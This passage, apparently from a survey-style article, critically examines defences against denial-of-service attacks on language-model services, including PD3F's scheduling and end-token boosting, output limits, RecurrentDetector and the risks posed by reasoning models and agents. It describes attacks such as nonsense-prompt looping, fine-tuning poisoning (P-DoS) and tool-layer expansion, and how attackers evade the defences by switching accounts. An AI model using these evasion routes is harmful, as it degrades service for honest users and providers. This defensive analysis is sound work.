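S₀ is the starting score, L_max is the system's output limit, and L_min is twice the average length of a benign answer. If L_max is 4,096 tokens, the attacker's L_u falls from 4,096 to about 2,720.

### Raising the probability of an ending

Once an answer passes L_u, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence token more likely. A language model first gives each token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. PD3F replaces the end token's logit ℓ with

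ℓ′ = d(η − 1/k)(ℓ + γr)

In this formula, *k* is the number of tokens written past L_u, and *r* is how often the most repeated token has appeared since then. The gap *d* is the average difference so far between the highest logit and the end token's logit, and η is a constant.

Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 25 and the end token has a logit of 5, so *d* is 20. Let η be 1/8 and γ be 2, and let a single token make up a quarter of the text. After 24 extra tokens, *r* is 6 and the end token's logit has risen to 28.3. If these were the only two possible tokens, the probability of ending the answer at this point would be about 97%.

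The factor in the first brackets reaches zero at *k* = 1/η, so a smaller η makes the answer end later. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, attack answers ran to 4,096 tokens without the adjustment, and the end token's logit stayed low throughout. With L_u set to 1,000, answers ended at around 1,000 tokens, and they ran longer with smaller values of η, as expected.

The count *r* covers single tokens, so commas and common words in a good essay also raise it. PD3F will therefore end a useful answer almost as readily as a looping one. The model can still stop in the middle of an argument, though an end-of-sequence token may look tidier than a hard cut.

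### The throughput tests

Zhang and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They list a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in their set-up but one with 14 billion in their results. Ten simulated honest users sent five requests each, from the same five question collections that Sivaroopan and colleagues later used for SHIELD. The published times and rates imply 60 requests in total, which fits two attackers who also sent five each.

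Of the three attacks, AutoDoS uses fluent prompts and GCG-DoS uses nonsense. In the third, P-DoS, the attacker adds a poisoned example to the model's fine-tuning data so that the model later writes far too much.

The researchers also removed parts of PD3F to see what each contributed. In one test they replaced the scores with round-robin scheduling, in which users take turns, and in another they left the end token's probability unchanged. The rates below are in honest requests per minute, and the times are in minutes for all requests.

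| Model and attack | Honest rate, full PD3F | Honest rate, round-robin | Total time, full PD3F | Total time, end token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, AutoDoS | 1.71 | 0.82 | 91 | 213 |
| Llama 8B, GCG-DoS | 2.92 | 2.19 | 26 | 67 |
| Llama 8B, P-DoS | 3.67 | 2.60 | 31 | 77 |
| Llama 70B, AutoDoS | 0.26 | 0.09 | 313 | 1,132 |
| Llama 70B, GCG-DoS | 0.39 | 0.22 | 130 | 174 |
| Llama 70B, P-DoS | 0.41 | 0.30 | 170 | 518 |

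Both parts of the defence help. The scores help most under AutoDoS, where they at least double the honest rate. Raising the end token's probability cuts the total time by more than half in every case except GCG-DoS on Llama 70B, where it saves about a quarter.

### What the "up to 500%" figure compares

According to its abstract, PD3F improved "users' access capacity by up to 500%" during an attack. This is the gain in honest users' throughput under AutoDoS over a first-come, first-served queue. The gain over round-robin, in which users take turns, was about 200%. Round-robin is the fairer baseline because a provider can use it without measuring anything.

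The PD3F paper defines honest throughput as the number of honest requests divided by the time taken to process all requests. For Llama 8B under AutoDoS, 50 honest requests and a total time of 91 minutes would give 0.55 requests a minute, but the paper reports 1.71. The reported rate would fit if timing stopped when the last honest request finished, after about 29 minutes. Because PD3F moves attackers' requests toward the end of the queue, this way of counting leaves out much of the time spent processing them.

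The researchers also processed one request at a time in the tests, a setting they chose to maximise the defence's effect, so a single long answer delayed every request waiting behind it. In a service that processes many requests together, each attack would do less harm, and reordering the queue would probably help less.

Averaged over the three attacks, overall throughput was 160% higher than with first-come, first-served scheduling on Llama 8B, but only 27% higher on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% higher on the 72-billion-parameter one. The advantage in throughput for honest users grew as the share of attackers among users rose from 2 in 22 to 2 in 5.

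PD3F only partly restores normal service during an attack. With PD3F in place and no attack, Llama 8B served 8.54 honest requests a minute. This fell to 20% of that rate under AutoDoS, 34% under GCG-DoS and 43% under P-DoS. These rates are still much better than with no defence, but honest users would notice the slowdown.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PD3F preserves normal performance without an attack, but Llama 70B's throughput fell from 0.63 requests a minute with first-come, first-served scheduling to 0.38 with PD3F. Computing the indices and reordering the queue took less than a hundredth of a second, which can't explain the drop. The other five models ranged from slightly slower to somewhat faster with PD3F.

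The researchers checked answer quality by running 100 questions from each of three benchmarks on three models. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 4 or 5 percentage points on all three models, while Llama 8B's score in school mathematics rose from 72% to 90%. With only 100 questions per score, the small declines could easily be chance. The questions also need short answers, so they barely test whether PD3F cuts long ones short.

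A queue can help even if it doesn't detect attacks. The survey describes a 2025 test by Barek and colleagues, who put a queue between a web service and three older models (GPT-2, BLOOM and OPT) and sent it 120, 300 and 600 requests. The average time per request was 21 to 35 seconds, and the service scaled almost in proportion to the load. The queue smooths out bursts of requests and keeps the server from collapsing, but it doesn't shorten the answers that attacks trigger.

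### How PD3F compares with detectors that read text

Zhang and colleagues compared PD3F with eight other defences. Here, "works" and "fails" are their verdicts across all the models tested, and "partly" means the result depended on the model.

| Defence | AutoDoS | GCG-DoS | P-DoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Fails | Works | Works |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares distributions | Fails | Fails | Works |
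| Judge that reads the prompt | Works | Works | Fails |
| Judge that reads the answer | Fails | Works | Works |
| Small random changes to the prompt | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Rewriting the prompt | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Two length-control methods (DSC and SQ-VAE) | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| PD3F | Works | Works | Works |

The perplexity figures explain the first row. On the three models with published figures, perplexity was about 12 to 16 for benign prompts, 843 to over 17,000 for GCG-DoS prompts, and only 3.4 to 3.6 for AutoDoS prompts, which made the AutoDoS prompts more predictable than benign ones. A filter that also flagged very low perplexity would have caught them here, but it might reject benign prompts that users had drafted with a language model.

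The judge that read the prompt caught AutoDoS and GCG-DoS but missed P-DoS entirely on the three models with detailed results. P-DoS relies on a poisoned model, so there is little in the prompt for a judge to detect. This is the best argument for measuring output, since a long answer uses the same resources whether the prompt or the model caused it.

PD3F's average F1 score was 97 on AutoDoS and 99 on the other two attacks. These scores are not comparable with SHIELD's, because SHIELD must classify an input before the model generates any output, whereas PD3F can use the length of the finished answer. A 4,096-token answer is easy to distinguish from a 200-token one.

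The researchers' measure of false alarms, the "false prediction rate", is one minus precision, so it would rise if attacks were rarer than in the test. It averaged about 1% but was 5% to 7% on Mistral. Some results also contradict each other. For AutoDoS on the smallest Qwen model, the researchers report perfect precision and recall but an F1 score of 95, when it should be 100.

None of the attack sets hid a short nonsense fragment in a longer ordinary request. One GCG-DoS prompt printed in the paper comes fairly close. It opens with a readable instruction to repeat a word and continues with nonsense. The prompt was 85 tokens long, and the model tried to explain its pieces one by one in a 4,096-token answer.

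A mixed prompt should be no harder for PD3F to detect than any other prompt that draws an equally long answer. But with EOGen's mixed prompts, Phi-3's answers were on average only 2.7 times as long as with an instruction alone, which would put the consumption index close to the example's threshold of 2.6. PD3F would therefore catch the runs with very long answers but miss many of the milder ones, which waste less.

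### Attackers with many accounts

PD3F is the defence that Sivaroopan and colleagues criticise because an attacker can switch accounts and other users can still send the same attack.

PD3F measures each request separately and can end an answer while the model is writing it, but the length at which it intervenes, L_u, depends on the user's score. For a new user, who has the starting score, L_u equals the system's maximum, so PD3F doesn't shorten the first answer. The measurements from that answer affect only the same user's later requests.

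The table continues the earlier example with an attacker who stays on one account. It assumes that running time falls in proportion to output, that each answer ends about 25 tokens after L_u, and that the user regains no points while waiting.

| Attack | Score before it | L_u | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 4,096 | 4,000 |
| Second | 63 | 2,720 | 2,750 |
| Third | 37 | 1,780 | 1,800 |
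| Fourth | 21 | 1,160 | 1,180 |
| Fifth | 10 | 750 | 780 |

The five attacks produce about 10,500 tokens. Five new accounts sending one attack each would produce 20,000, the same as with no suppression. The objection is therefore correct for an attacker who can open accounts freely. The scores would still give some protection, because honest users with earned points would go ahead of the new accounts in the queue.

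A provider could start new users on a lower score. At half the normal starting score, L_u would be about 2,250 tokens for the first answer. This would limit disposable accounts, but also honest new users who want long answers. Requiring a payment card would make accounts harder to replace, and it would not shorten anyone's answers.

Scoring by account can also penalise innocent users. If a company runs a public chatbot through one account, a single malicious visitor could lower the score for all its customers. To avoid this, the company would have to pass on a separate identifier for each visitor, and an attacker might be able to change that too.

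The second part of the objection is also correct, because PD3F keeps no record of the prompt. If ten users send the same nonsense fragment, PD3F has to measure ten long answers. SHIELD can store the fragment after the first answer and reject exact copies from any user. PD3F could flag for SHIELD the prompts whose answers were unusually long but stopped before the token limit.

### Fixed output limits

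A fixed limit on output applies from an attacker's first request, and switching accounts doesn't avoid it, but the right number is hard to choose. In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99.7% of answers in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, were shorter than 2,000 tokens, and about 78% were no longer than 400.

On that evidence, a limit of 2,000 would cut off at most three answers in a thousand, while a limit of 400 would cut off more than a fifth. The higher limit would still let an attacker get an answer at least five times as long as most answers to honest users. It would also affect some users far more than others, since the few very long answers probably include many reports and programs.

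ShareGPT is a poor guide to setting output limits for newer models, which write more. A limit of 2,000 would probably cut off a large share of GPT-5's ordinary answers, judging by its average in BenchOverflow. A provider needs to base the limit on the answers of the model it runs and revise it when the model changes.

### Detecting repetition inside the model

A more selective approach is to stop only answers that have fallen into a loop. Yu and colleagues built RecurrentDetector, which looks for repetition in the model's internal activity instead of in its text. For each token, it records which neurons (small computing units) in the model's layers are active. It then measures the similarity of two tokens, *i* and *j*, as

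S(i, j) = neurons in the same state for both tokens / all neurons

For each token, the detector records the highest similarity to any other token in the sequence. This similarity stayed around 0.85 in normal answers and rose above 0.95 in loops. It also rises in loops that a rule looking for exact repetition could miss, such as when a model writes the same database command again and again with different names.

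RecurrentDetector checks an answer when it reaches 400 tokens and after each new token. A small neural network takes the list of highest similarities as input, in their original order and sorted by size, and determines whether to stop the answer. The survey reports an added delay of 0.36 milliseconds. If the model were already looping at 400 tokens, stopping it there instead of at 2,000 would cut the output by 80%.

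The researchers collected examples of loops with an evolutionary search similar to EOGen's. It found 2,388 nonsense prompts that made eight models reach their output limit. The search needed an average of 3 attempts for Gemma-2-2B, 163 for Llama 3 8B and 1,137 for GPT-4o. The researchers read 100 of the answers from each model, and all 800 were repetitive.

On six open-weight models, RecurrentDetector had an accuracy of 95.24%, an F1 score of 87 and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. These figures imply that it caught about 86% of loops. If the false-alarm rate applies to every legitimate answer that reaches 400 tokens, and 22% of answers do, the detector would wrongly stop about 0.6% of all legitimate answers. A fixed limit of 2,000 tokens would cut off a smaller share on ShareGPT, but the detector would stop most loops much earlier.

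The tests used only nonsense prompts, but the detector should also work on mixed prompts that cause loops, because it doesn't depend on how the prompt looks. It is much less suited to fluent attacks such as AutoDoS, which make the model write at length without repeating itself. Some honest requests might also trigger it, such as a request for 200 similar database entries, which calls for text that closely resembles one of the loops the researchers found in GPT-4o mini.

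RecurrentDetector needs access to the model's internal state, so a company that rents a model through an API can't install it. According to the survey, an attacker might also evade it with loops that repeat the same meaning in different words. The detector already tolerates small variations, and it is unclear how much an attacker would have to change the wording.

### Long answers from reasoning models and agents

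Reasoning models are the hardest case for any defence based on output. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote about nine times as much for a competition mathematics problem as for a simple factual question. A limit that comfortably covers factual questions would stop the model before it answered most of the mathematics problems, and users would still have waited, and perhaps paid, for the unfinished reasoning.

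The survey warns that PD3F's thresholds may cause many false alarms in real use by flagging legitimate but demanding requests, such as long programs. On a reasoning model, the tendency index may instead fail to distinguish attacks from ordinary requests. If answers average 1,500 tokens and prompts 150, answer length dominates the benign averages too, and the index would be above 0.99 for easy questions, mathematics problems and attacks alike. Since one index would always be normal, PD3F would deduct only γ from the user's score, however long the answer, whether the user was an attacker or a mathematician.

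Raising the end token's probability while a model is still reasoning is also risky, because the model may stop without answering. It would be better to end the reasoning and let the model answer with what it has. The survey describes *Monitoring of Thought*, which can do something like this. An outside program checks the reasoning every 200 tokens and uses the special markers around it to stop redundant steps.

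Another method, *Word Salad Chopper*, trains a small classifier to use the model's internal state to recognise repeated passages. It cuts the reasoning after two long repeated passages or five short ones, then prompts the model to continue within a fixed budget. It shortened outputs by 13% to 57%. However, its developers designed it for efficiency, and the continuation can start looping again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences built specifically to stop runaway reasoning are still largely missing.

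AI agents carry out a task through many model calls and external tools, so an attack can use a lot of resources without any single call looking unusual. The survey cites attacks on the tool layer that expanded a single task to more than 60,000 tokens and slowed other work on the same hardware. Such a task could consist of 100 calls of 600 tokens each. To detect it, a provider would have to add up resource use over the whole task and compare the total with a separate baseline for agents, because their legitimate tasks can also take many calls.
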